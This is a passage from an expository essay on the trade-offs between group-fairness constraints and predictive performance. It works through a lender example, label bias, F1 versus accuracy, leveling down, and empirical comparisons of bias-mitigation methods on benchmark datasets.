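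*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) derives the optimal rules for criteria of this kind. Under predictive parity, the optimal rule uses one cutoff per group, but it sometimes selects the people below the cutoff instead of those above it. Sufficiency is stricter because it also requires rejected people to be equally likely to repay across groups. Its optimal rules are more complicated and treat people unfairly within every group but one.

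Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 experiments illustrate this on real data. They used COMPAS, with two groups, and ACSIncome, a large income dataset from a US census survey, with five groups. They averaged accuracy over 50 random runs and allowed groups to differ by up to 0.05 on each criterion, or 0.10 in the last row of the table. The single-criterion results come from an earlier post-processing method, included for comparison.

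| Dataset | Criteria | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Statistical parity | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| ACSIncome | Statistical parity | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ACSIncome | Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ACSIncome | Equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal repayment-type error among the rejected (false omission rate) | 0.78 | 0.57 |

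Enforcing statistical parity alone lowered accuracy by about one point on both COMPAS and ACSIncome. On COMPAS, a point is no more than the standard deviation between runs. The gap in selection rates fell from 0.28 to 0.06 on COMPAS and from 0.25 to 0.06 on ACSIncome. But the gap in precision widened from 0.07 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.23 to 0.35 on ACSIncome, the same conflict as in the lender's case.

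The larger losses come from the criteria and have little to do with the method. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best accuracy that any adjustment of the same scores could reach with access to the test labels. This was 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome with the first set of combined criteria, and 0.57 with the second, so their method was within a point of the limit.

A small loss of accuracy can have serious consequences when the outcome is rare and harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what fairness constraints would do to pretrial detention in Broward County, using records on 3,377 defendants and a rule that always detained 30% of them. Using one risk threshold for everyone would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. If detention rates were equalized, 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.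 The court would release an equal number of high-risk defendants in their place, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%. The estimated increase was 7% for equal false positive rates and 4% for a weaker form of parity that equalizes detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

"Violent crime" in these estimates means an arrest for a violent offense within two years. If police arrest members of one group more readily than members of another for the same conduct, the estimated cost includes that difference.

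### When the recorded labels are wrong

In the running example, suppose the lender's records wrongly list some of B's repayers as defaulters. Among the 20 people in B who score 0.4, 12 would actually repay, but the records show only eight. Aiming for parity, the lender selects all 20 and rejects ten of the people in A who score 0.6. Accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.75 when measured against the records, but rises from 0.76 to 0.77 when measured against who would actually repay. Changing decisions near the threshold reduces measured accuracy the least, and these are also the decisions where a modest error in the labels can turn a loss into a gain.

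Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint leads a learner back to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. In their model, the training data for group A is correct, but some of group B's true positives may be missing or labeled as negatives.

Suppose there are 600 people in A and 300 in B, and that the best classifier selects half of each group and is wrong about a third of the people in each. It selects 150 people from B, of whom 100 are truly positive. If 70 of those 100 are missing from the data, the data contain 30 positives and 50 negatives among the people the learner should select. Rejecting them all produces 30 errors on the recorded data, while selecting them all produces 50, so the learner rejects everyone in B.

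Equal opportunity prevents this. If the learner rejects everyone in B, the true positive rate there is zero, so it must reject everyone in A too. That would avoid 20 recorded errors in B but add 100 in A, so the learner keeps the best classifier. That classifier also satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The missing positives were lost at random, so the true positive rate in B is still two thirds (30 of the 45 that remain), the same as in A.

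The general condition makes the same comparison. When positives are missing, the learner recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is B's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate and β is the share of B's positives that remain in the data. The left-hand side is 0.18 in this example. Blum and Stangl proved a longer version that covers both kinds of bias together. It always holds if B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the error rate is below one third, however severe the bias. If the condition fails, the constrained learner ends up rejecting everybody or accepting everybody.

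Other interventions recover the best classifier in fewer situations:

| Intervention | Positives missing | Positives mislabeled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, if the condition holds | Recovers, if a similar condition holds | Recovers, if the longer condition holds |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, if the condition holds | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's positives | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

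Equalized odds fails when positives are mislabeled as negatives because the best classifier selects those people, and the records count them as false positives. The classifier then appears to have a higher false positive rate in group B than in group A, so the constraint rules it out.

Reweighting can fail when two errors cancel in the totals. Suppose B has 240 people, 60 of them truly positive, and the records mislabel half of the positives and lose two thirds of the negatives. That leaves 30 recorded positives among 120 people, which is still a quarter, so the weights change nothing. But half of the people the classifier should select now have a negative label, and any further bias would lead the learner to reject all of B.

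Statistical parity fails when positives are missing from the data. In the example with 300 people in B, the best classifier selects 80 of the 195 who remain, or 41%, compared with 50% of A. Parity would force the learner to select too many people from B. Blum and Stangl also rule out statistical parity for mislabeled positives, but this seems too strong. Mislabeling doesn't remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier still selects half of each group and satisfies parity.

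Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) support this last point with simulations in *Unlocking Fairness*. They created datasets with both true and biased labels, trained classifiers on the biased labels, and varied the amount of bias. They did the same with COMPAS, treating its recorded labels as the truth and adding bias. The methods that pursued statistical parity sometimes had lower F1 scores than an ordinary classifier when measured against the biased labels, but they had higher scores when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

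These simulations assume that the true labels are unrelated to the protected attribute. Wick and colleagues had to discard records from COMPAS to make this true. When they kept the original records, parity reduced F1 when label bias was low and improved it only when the bias was large enough. So parity helps when the bias in the labels outweighs the real difference between the groups.

*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also tested bias in who gets into the training set. Reweighing and a parity penalty on the training data then overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A penalty calculated on a separate pool of unlabeled people kept the selection rates nearly equal. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper contains no analysis of real bias and that the method assumes the unlabeled pool is fair.

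Dutta, Wei and colleagues proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which the best accuracy and the best fairness are compatible. The same classifier that shows a trade-off on the data at hand shows none on these distributions. The proof establishes only that such distributions exist, not that the real population follows one. A lender needs to know whether it does before dismissing a measured accuracy cost as an artifact of biased data.

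*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's theorem to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, provided the most accurate classifier is both fair and robust. Requiring fairness rules out any real conflict between accuracy and fairness, so the theorem can only show how to recover a fair optimum where one exists.

### Evidence from real labels

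Testing the argument without simulation requires a dataset with two labels per person, one biased and one more trustworthy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one that covers 856 school students. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each student would do, and the more trustworthy labels are how the student actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained a range of mitigation methods on the guesses and averaged the results over five random splits.

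Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when scored against the guesses, but the same models were more accurate when scored against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed. Those with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the results, so a developer who picked a method by the usual test would have picked a poor one.

This is the most direct evidence for the biased-label argument, but it comes from one small dataset. Defrance and colleagues point out that datasets with two labels are rare and often small, and that even the actual results probably contain some bias. The biased labels here are also human guesses, so the case is closer to hiring, where the label may be a manager's opinion, than to lending, where it is usually a payment record.

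The argument therefore applies to some benchmark datasets much better than to others. Defrance and colleagues regard the census survey data as free of label bias, though not of other biases, and accuracy fell there as they tightened the fairness limit. The ten points lost on ACSIncome are probably a real loss in predicting income. Discrimination may be one reason some groups earn less, but the label still correctly records what people earned. Someone who wants parity there has to make the moral argument that the decision shouldn't follow income so closely, and that argument doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

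Label bias is more plausible in COMPAS. Wick and colleagues note that its labels cover only two years and assume that police catch every offender. Nobody knows how large the resulting error is or which group it favors, so the one-point and seven-point losses in the table above could be too high or too low.

Collecting more data with the same bias can't show whether B's recorded base rate of 34% is correct, because different true rates can produce the same records. The lender would see 34% if 34 of every 100 members would repay, or if 58 would repay and the records missed 24 of them.

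How far B's true base rate could exceed the recorded one depends on the assumed pattern of errors. If the records miss B's repayers at random, they can miss at most a tenth of them, because nine in ten people who score 0.9 have a positive label. B's true base rate then can't be above 38%, so most of the gap with A would be real, and so would most of the accuracy loss from parity. If the errors are concentrated among people with low scores, the true base rate could be 58%, and selecting more people from B could make the lender more accurate.

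## How the cost looks in F1 rather than accuracy

A fairness intervention can lower accuracy and raise F1 at the same time. Suppose the lender in the running example keeps A's threshold at 0.5 and lowers B's to 0.4, so it also approves the 20 people in B who score 0.4. On average, eight of them would repay and 12 would default. B's selection rate rises from 30% to 50%, and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths test. Accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.76, while F1 rises from 138/182 = 0.758 to 154/202 = 0.762.

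This change lowers accuracy by two points but slightly raises F1, so whether a study reports a loss or a gain depends on which metric it uses.

### The threshold that maximizes F1

F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of people approved and the number who would repay. Approving one more person who would repay with probability s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2s, the ratio of the two additions, is greater than F1, so the cutoff for s is half of F1, or 0.379 at an F1 of 0.758. The cutoff for accuracy is always 0.5. Approving people who score between 0.379 and 0.5 therefore raises F1 and lowers accuracy, and B's 0.4 scorers are in that range.

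Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. The measure it proposes is highest when the threshold is half the precision, so switching to that measure would not bring the threshold back to 0.5 either.

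If the lender tunes a single threshold for F1, it approves the 130 people who score 0.4 or more, for an F1 of 0.766 and an accuracy of 0.74. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, or 0.383, so the lender approves people who score 0.4 and rejects those who score 0.1.

The rule needs calibrated scores, and some mitigation methods leave scores uncalibrated. For example, reweighing with group as an input lowers the scores in A and raises them in B. For uncalibrated scores, Lipton and colleagues' theorem compares the true odds of a positive label at each score with the Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN). In practice, a developer would search for the best threshold on validation data.

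Under the F1-maximizing rule, the decision about one person also depends on who else is in the pool. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a person with a probability of 0.1. The rule selects this person if that is the highest probability in the pool. If everyone else in a large pool has a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about one third and the rule rejects them.

The same thing happens if the lender tunes a threshold for each group's own F1. Each threshold is half the group's best F1. A's best F1 is 0.814, so its threshold is 0.407 and its applicants who score 0.4 are still rejected. B's best F1 is 0.690, so its threshold is 0.345 and its applicants who score 0.4 are accepted. A lender with no interest in fairness would therefore arrive at the same intervention described above. When a mitigation method raises F1, some or all of the gain may come from this kind of threshold tuning.

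F1 can also be high for a useless classifier. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier gives everyone the same score, F1 is highest when it labels everyone positive, which gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate. In the running example, approving all 200 applicants gives an F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.46. It also satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. On German Credit, where 70% of people have the favorable label, approving everyone gives an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.23 on Bank. An intervention that pushes a model towards approving everyone can therefore appear to do little harm when measured by F1 if the favorable label is common.

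### Which label counts as positive

All the F1 values above treat repayment as the positive label. If default is the positive label, lowering B's threshold reduces F1 from 0.798 to 0.758, a loss of four points instead of a gain of 0.4 points. Macro-F1 falls from 0.778 to 0.760. Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, as in classifying tumors.

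Langenberg, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making*, found the same divergence on real data. They trained a logistic regression on COMPAS, with no new offense as the positive label, and the threshold that gave the best F1 was 0.42.

| COMPAS model | Accuracy | F1 | Gap in selection rates (black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.713 | −0.261 |
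| Threshold 0.42, chosen for F1 | 0.653 | 0.732 | −0.180 |
| Reweighing | 0.655 | 0.699 | +0.043 |

Langenberg and colleagues take the second row as evidence that fairness and performance need not conflict. That holds for F1, but the model did not get better at distinguishing defendants with a new offense from those without one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.669 to 0.636. A likelier explanation for the narrower gap is that a lower threshold labels more people "no new offense" in both groups, which leaves less room for the groups to differ.

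Lowering the threshold and reweighing each reduced accuracy by about two points, but lowering the threshold raised F1 by 1.9 points, while reweighing reduced it by 1.4. The reweighed model's F1 was therefore 3.3 points lower than that of the model tuned for F1. Tuning the reweighed model's threshold as well might close some of that gap.

Their other dataset records whether law students passed the bar exam, which most did. The unmitigated model had an F1 of 0.975 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.566, where guessing scores 0.5. Reweighing raised balanced accuracy to 0.731 but changed F1 by only 0.001, so F1 reflected almost none of its effect on the model.

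### Parity at different selection rates

Statistical parity doesn't determine what share of each group the lender approves. In the table below, the lender always approves the highest scorers within each group.

| Selection rate, A and B | Accuracy | F1 (repayment positive) | F1 (default positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% (no parity) | 0.78 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.72 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
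| 40% and 40% | 0.75 | 0.709 | 0.781 |
| 45% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.72 | 0.736 | 0.702 |

Parity at 40%, 45% and 50% gives the same accuracy, but F1 at 50% is three points higher than at 40% on the repayment label and two points lower on the default label.

The drop in F1 also depends on the baseline. Compared with the original classifier, F1 falls by 1.9 points (before rounding) with parity at 50% and by 4.9 with parity at 40%. Compared with the classifier tuned for F1, which scored 0.766, it falls by 2.6 and 5.6 points, respectively.

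Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions only if the number of people selected changes. In the running example, the number of correct decisions is 2TP + 108 minus the number selected, and F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number selected and 92. If the number selected is fixed, both depend only on TP, so they rise or fall together. Parity at 45% keeps the number of loans at 90 but changes who gets them, which lowers F1 by 3.3 points from the original classifier's. Raising the rate from 45% to 50% approves ten more people and recovers 1.4 of those points.

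Published comparisons often mix these two effects. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied several mitigation methods to a version of the Adult dataset in which 23.9% of people have the positive label. One method selected 0.5% of people and another 39.3%. A model that selects 0.5% can reach an F1 of at most about 0.04 and an accuracy of at most 0.77. At 39.3%, the maximums are 0.76 and 0.85. Comparing the two models on F1 therefore mostly measures how many people each one selects. Goethals and colleagues argue that researchers should separate the prediction model from the decision about how many people to select, since real organizations often have a quota or a budget.

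An untuned baseline can change the measured F1 cost by more than the intervention does. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows how much threshold tuning can matter, using 100,000 synthetic examples on which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. Without tuning, the best classifier reached 58.0%. With tuning, two of the three methods reached the optimum. If researchers tune the mitigated model's threshold but leave the baseline at its default, a gap like this can hide a real fairness cost or make it look like a gain.

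### Leveling down

Suppose the lender reaches parity by changing its decisions about only one group. It could cut A's selection rate from 60% to 30%, which takes loans away from 30 people in A, 21 of whom would have repaid, without helping anyone in B. It could instead raise B's rate from 30% to 60%, which gives loans to nine more people who would repay and 21 more who would default. Accuracy is 0.72 either way, but F1, with repayment as the positive class, is 0.632 if the lender cuts A's rate and 0.736 if it raises B's.

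Philosophers call the first route leveling down, and use it as an objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself. On that view, taking loans away from A and giving nothing to B would improve something. The two routes have the same accuracy but different F1 scores, and which one scores higher depends on which outcome is labeled positive. With default as the positive label, the first route scores 0.774 and the second 0.702.

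Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version in image classifiers. They tested fairness methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as eyeglasses, and compared the results for people labeled male and everyone else. The existing methods narrowed the gaps in true positive and false positive rates because accuracy fell for both groups, and fell further for the group that the model had served better. All but one of the fairness methods also lowered the true positive rate, which is the rate that equal opportunity compares between groups.

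Their explanation starts from how closely a large neural network fits its training data. If training error is near zero, it is near zero for both groups, so a constraint that compares their error rates on the training set has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the model generalizes better for one group than the other. A random or constant classifier satisfies equalized odds, so anything that adds noise to training will tend to narrow the gap by making the model worse for everyone.

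Zietlow and colleagues instead generated synthetic training images, concentrating on whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. With two groups and 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse group rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, and the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The worst group gained much more when they split people into four groups by sex and true label and used 160,000 images. Its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

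This is good evidence about large image models, but it applies less well to the lender's problem, because simpler models on tabular data still make many training errors that a constraint can redistribute. Zietlow and colleagues also limit their argument to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, which excludes statistical parity.

One response is to replace equality with a minimum. In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell proposed that every group should have at least a set selection rate, precision or recall, which they called "leveling up". With a minimum selection rate of 50%, the lender would leave A's approvals unchanged and approve B's 0.4 scorers, which is the same intervention that opened this section. A minimum for recall alone is easy to abuse, because the lender can meet it by approving everyone.

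*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the equality requirement and adds that no group's outcome may fall below a baseline for that group. If loans are the benefit and current selection rates are the baselines, the lender can only reach parity at 60% or more. Moving from parity at 50% to parity at 60% lowers accuracy by another three points, but lowers F1 on the repayment label by only 0.4 points. However, most of the extra loans go to people who would default, and a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off. A higher selection rate is a clearer benefit for scholarships than for credit.

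Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, question whether the objection describes group fairness correctly. They argue that a fairness criterion tests whether a system's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, and doesn't describe the ideal distribution of benefits. One of their examples is a teacher who gives every student in a small group a C when the whole class deserves a B. Comparing group averages exposes the bias, even for someone who doesn't believe equal grades are good in themselves. But they accept that enforcing such a criterion can still level down. They also note that some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, defend equality as an account of justice even when it levels down, before weighing it against other values.

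That distinction seems right to me for diagnosing a gap, but it doesn't help a developer who trains a model to minimize the gap. Training will reduce the gap in whichever way lowers the chosen metric least.

### What a report of an F1 loss should state

Many studies omit information needed to interpret an F1 loss. Chen and colleagues noted that some earlier papers reported F1 for the favorable label only. Researchers who report an F1 loss should name the positive label, because the numeric codes differ between benchmark files. They should also say how they chose the threshold, and on which data, for both the baseline and the mitigated model. Finally, they should report how many people each model selects, since this accounts for much of the change in F1.

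Detecting leveling down requires results for each group, on a measure that reflects what the group's members care about. Zietlow and colleagues recommend the accuracy of the worst-served group. But in the running example, lowering B's threshold to 0.4 reduces B's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.74 while raising the share of B's repayers who get a loan from 62% to 85%.

The baseline can even determine whether an intervention counts as leveling down. The table gives F1 on the repayment label.

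| Classifier | Selection rate, A and B | F1 overall | F1 for A | F1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 60% and 30% | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.656 |
| One threshold tuned for F1 | 80% and 50% | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.690 |
| Parity at 50% | 50% and 50% | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.690 |

Compared with the first classifier, 10 people in A lose loans under parity and 20 people in B gain them. Compared with the second, 30 people in A lose loans and nothing changes for B.

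## How often and how much performance falls in large comparisons

The loss depends on the data, the model, the method and the metric, so one experiment on one dataset is weak evidence of the typical loss. Chen and colleagues varied all four. They tested the ten mitigation methods in AIF360 and two from software engineering research. Three of the AIF360 methods let the user choose which measure guides the correction, and counting each choice separately gives 17 variants. They applied these to the eight benchmark tasks with seven types of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One variant ran on only six tasks, so there were 938 combinations. Repeating each one 50 times produced 46,900 mitigated models.

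For each combination, they compared the 50 mitigated models with 50 unmitigated ones using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be lower than those in the other. They counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05.

| Result after mitigation | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Performance metric fell significantly (average of 11 metrics) | 53% |
| Performance metric fell significantly, with a large effect | 42% |
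| Accuracy fell significantly | 66% |
| Fairness gap narrowed significantly (average of four measures) | 46% |
| Statistical parity gap narrowed | 59% |
| Equal opportunity gap narrowed | 52% |
| Average odds difference narrowed | 50% |
| Error rate difference narrowed | 24% |

The share of significant falls ranged from 42% to 66% across the 11 metrics. Accuracy had the highest share, so a study that reports only accuracy will show a fall more often than one that reports any other single metric. The 46% for fairness is an average of four measures, one of which, the error rate difference, tended to move in the opposite direction from the other three. Without it, the average would be 54%.

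Changes in accuracy and in F1 on the favorable label were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.41 (1 would mean that the two always rank the combinations in the same order). This correlation was significantly positive in only 27 of the 56 pairings of task and model. The correlation between changes in accuracy and in macro-F1 was higher, at 0.67. Changes in F1 on the two labels had a slight negative correlation (−0.16), as expected if many methods mainly change how many people the model selects.

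Which method appears to reduce performance least depends on the metric. For each pairing of task and model, Chen and colleagues ranked the variants from smallest loss to largest, then averaged the ranks. Reject-option classification guided by equal opportunity had an average rank of 11 on accuracy, 5 on macro-F1 and 2 on macro-recall (the average of recall on the two labels). Reweighing's ranks varied less, at 4, 6 and 7.

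Reweighing lowered performance least overall. It significantly lowered performance in 27% of scenarios (a scenario is one metric on one pairing of task and model), and the effect was large in 10%. Learned fair representations lowered performance with a large effect in 89% of scenarios, but also narrowed fairness gaps most often, in 71%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that learned representations blur the features, while reweighing changes neither features nor labels. Only seven of the 17 variants, including reweighing, significantly improved fairness in more than half of their scenarios.

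These shares also depend on which models the researchers include. An earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness* (2022), covered only the three traditional models. Performance fell significantly in 58% of its 402 combinations, and reweighing lowered performance in 33% of scenarios, compared with 27% in the later version. If the later version kept those results unchanged, performance fell significantly in about 49% of the combinations that used neural networks.

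### What random overwriting would achieve

A loss of accuracy is easier to judge against the loss from a deliberately crude method. Max Hort, Jie M. Zhang, Federica Sarro and Mark Harman presented such a baseline, Fairea, at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021. Fairea replaces a random 10% of the unmitigated model's predictions with the most common label in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same label and the groups' selection rates are equal. The line through the resulting accuracy and fairness scores shows how much accuracy a developer could keep at each level of fairness without a real mitigation method.

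In the running example, the most common label is "would not repay", so Fairea turns approvals into rejections. The original classifier has an accuracy of 0.78 and a selection gap of 30 points. Overwriting half the predictions gives 0.66 and 15 points, and overwriting all of them gives 0.54 and no gap. Each point taken off the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. Fairea sorts a mitigated model into one of five regions:

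| Region | Performance | Fairness gap | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Narrows | Accuracy 0.79, gap 20 points |
| Good | Falls, but less than under random overwriting | Narrows | Accuracy 0.75, no gap |
| Poor | Falls more than under random overwriting | Narrows | Accuracy 0.70, gap 25 points |
| Inverted | Rises | Widens | Accuracy 0.79, gap 35 points |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Widens | Accuracy 0.76, gap 35 points |

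A decision rule can be bad even if Fairea classes its result as "good". The score-only rule that approves the people who score 0.6 and rejects the strongest applicants has an accuracy of 0.58 and no gap. Fairea would class it as good because random overwriting reaches an accuracy of only 0.54 when there is no gap.

Fairea's baseline is also much harder to beat on some datasets than on others. On Bank, where 87.3% of people have the same label, a model with 90% accuracy loses only 2.7 points if Fairea overwrites every prediction with that label. On COMPAS, a model with 65% accuracy loses more than ten points. A method that lowers accuracy by four points to reach parity would therefore be good on COMPAS but poor on Bank. Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on Bank and the best on COMPAS, and attributed this to balanced datasets being easier to classify. At least for accuracy, part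 of the explanation must be that the baseline is easier to beat on balanced data.

The replacement label also affects accuracy. Hort's *Fairea* code, on GitHub under maxhort, includes tests of 0, 1 and a random label as replacements. Of these, the majority label normally reduces accuracy the least.

Chen and colleagues built 840 such baselines and classified every run separately. Reweighing was win-win in 27% of runs and good in 50%, the highest combined share of any variant. It was lose-lose in 12% and poor or inverted in the remaining 11%. A variant of calibrated equalized odds that changes some output labels at random had the lowest combined share, 13%, and was lose-lose in 68% of runs.

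Across all variants, 25% of runs were lose-lose, a rate that chance alone could produce. Each run has its own random split, while the baseline is an average over 50. A method that changed nothing would therefore perform below the baseline in about half its runs and show a wider gap in about half. If the noise in performance and the noise in the gap were independent, a quarter of its runs would be lose-lose and another quarter win-win. The overall 25% is therefore weak evidence that mitigation methods commonly make both performance and the gap worse. The 68% is far too high to be chance, so it is good evidence of harm.

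Some of the harm also comes from scoring a method on a fairness measure other than the one that guides it. The reject-option variant guided by statistical parity was lose-lose in 1.3% of runs when scored on parity and accuracy, but in 22.6% when scored on average odds difference and accuracy. The variant guided by average odds was lose-lose in 17.3% of runs when scored on its own measure and accuracy, and in 32.0% when scored on parity and accuracy.

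No variant had the best result in every scenario. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then optimizes for fairness and performance together, was best in 30% of scenarios, more than any other variant. Optimized pre-processing, which learns a random transformation of features and labels, was best in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none of the scenarios on Adult or German Credit.

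### The size of the losses

A count of significant results gives a loss of a tenth of a point the same weight as a loss of ten points. On Adult, the accuracy of a model that is 85% accurate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across random test sets. A "large" effect of 0.8 standard deviations is therefore a loss of only a quarter of a point, or about 34 more errors among 13,567 people. On German Credit, the test set is much smaller, so the standard deviation for the same model type is about 2.5 points and a large effect is a loss of two points. With 50 runs on each side, the significance test would flag a loss of little more than a tenth of a point on Adult about half the time.

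*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) reports how much performance fell, which the larger study does not. It tested 11 methods on five datasets and four types of model, with 20 repeats. When the methods targeted one protected attribute, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points and macro-F1 by 0.7. When they targeted two at once, such as sex and race, the average drops were 2.0 and 1.3. The table gives the results for two attributes, in percentage points. The last column is the change in the selection gap between groups defined by both attributes together.

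| Method | What it changes | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Training objective | −1.4 | −7.4 | −5.6 |
| MAAT | Combines several models | −0.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Final labels | −1.2 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| FairMask | Protected attribute, replaced by a guess from other features | −0.3 | −0.2 | −3.4 |
| Reweighing | Training weights | −0.1 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
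| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | −0.8 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Final labels | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training objective | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training records | −4.4 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Reject option | Labels near the threshold | −5.1 | +1.0 | +10.4 |
| Meta fair classifier | Training objective | −7.9 | −1.1 | +19.2 |

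The three methods with the largest accuracy losses did little or nothing for fairness on this measure, and two of them made the gap much wider, so their losses are hard to describe as a trade-off for fairness. Among the six methods that narrowed the gap by more than two points, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points, which is less than the overall average, and macro-F1 fell by 2.2, which is more. Three of the six lost a third of a percentage point of accuracy or less.

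Even these six removed only 15% to 42% of the gap on average. Each further step towards parity lowers performance by at least as much as the one before, so an organization that needs to close the whole gap should expect a larger loss than this.

When a method targeted one attribute, the gap on the other attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, a harm that performance metrics don't measure. In 29.1%, the effect was both significant and large.

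The losses on individual datasets vary more than the averages do. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. The table shows the results for Adult with sex as the protected attribute. It leaves out two ensembles and LTDD, a method that edits features. Each figure is an average over four types of model and three random splits.

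| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Selection gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.849 | 0.784 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| FairMask | 0.849 | 0.783 | 0.176 | 0.084 |
| Correlation tuning | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.133 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.826 | 0.752 | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| Reject option | 0.776 | 0.737 | 0.036 | 0.157 |

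Adversarial debiasing and the reject option both brought the selection gap below five points, but adversarial debiasing lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the reject option lost 7.3. Under Fairea's method, random overwriting would have lost about 7.8 points to close as much of the gap as the reject option did, so the reject option did barely better than random. Adversarial debiasing, however, more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. Correlation tuning, which adjusts the statistical link between the protected attribute and the label in the training data, lowered both gaps and lost 0.4 points of accuracy, although much of the selection gap remained.

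On COMPAS, the same method cut the selection gap between the sexes from 28 percentage points to 6, and accuracy went from 0.646 to 0.651. With only three splits, that half-point gain is probably noise, but accuracy did not visibly fall. Equalizing selection rates lowers accuracy only slightly when many people score near the threshold, and a model that is right 65% of the time scores most defendants near it.

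The credit card data had a gap of only 2.1 points between the sexes before mitigation, and the eight methods lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Tasks like this make the average accuracy loss across datasets look smaller because they have so little gap to correct. They can also produce odd gains, as when the reject option raised macro-F1 on this data from 0.648 to 0.689. It also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and slightly widened the gap, so the gain looks much more like the effect of a changed threshold than a benefit of mitigation.

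Averages over everyone also don't show which group loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured each group's rates under eight methods across 32 pairings of task and model, each with a single protected attribute. Reweighing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% on average and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. The advantaged group's true positive rate also fell and the disadvantaged group's rose, each by a little under six points. This differs from the leveling down that Zietlow and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose significantly in 61% of cases across the eight methods, which for a lender would mean more loans that end in default.

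### Other datasets, models and methods

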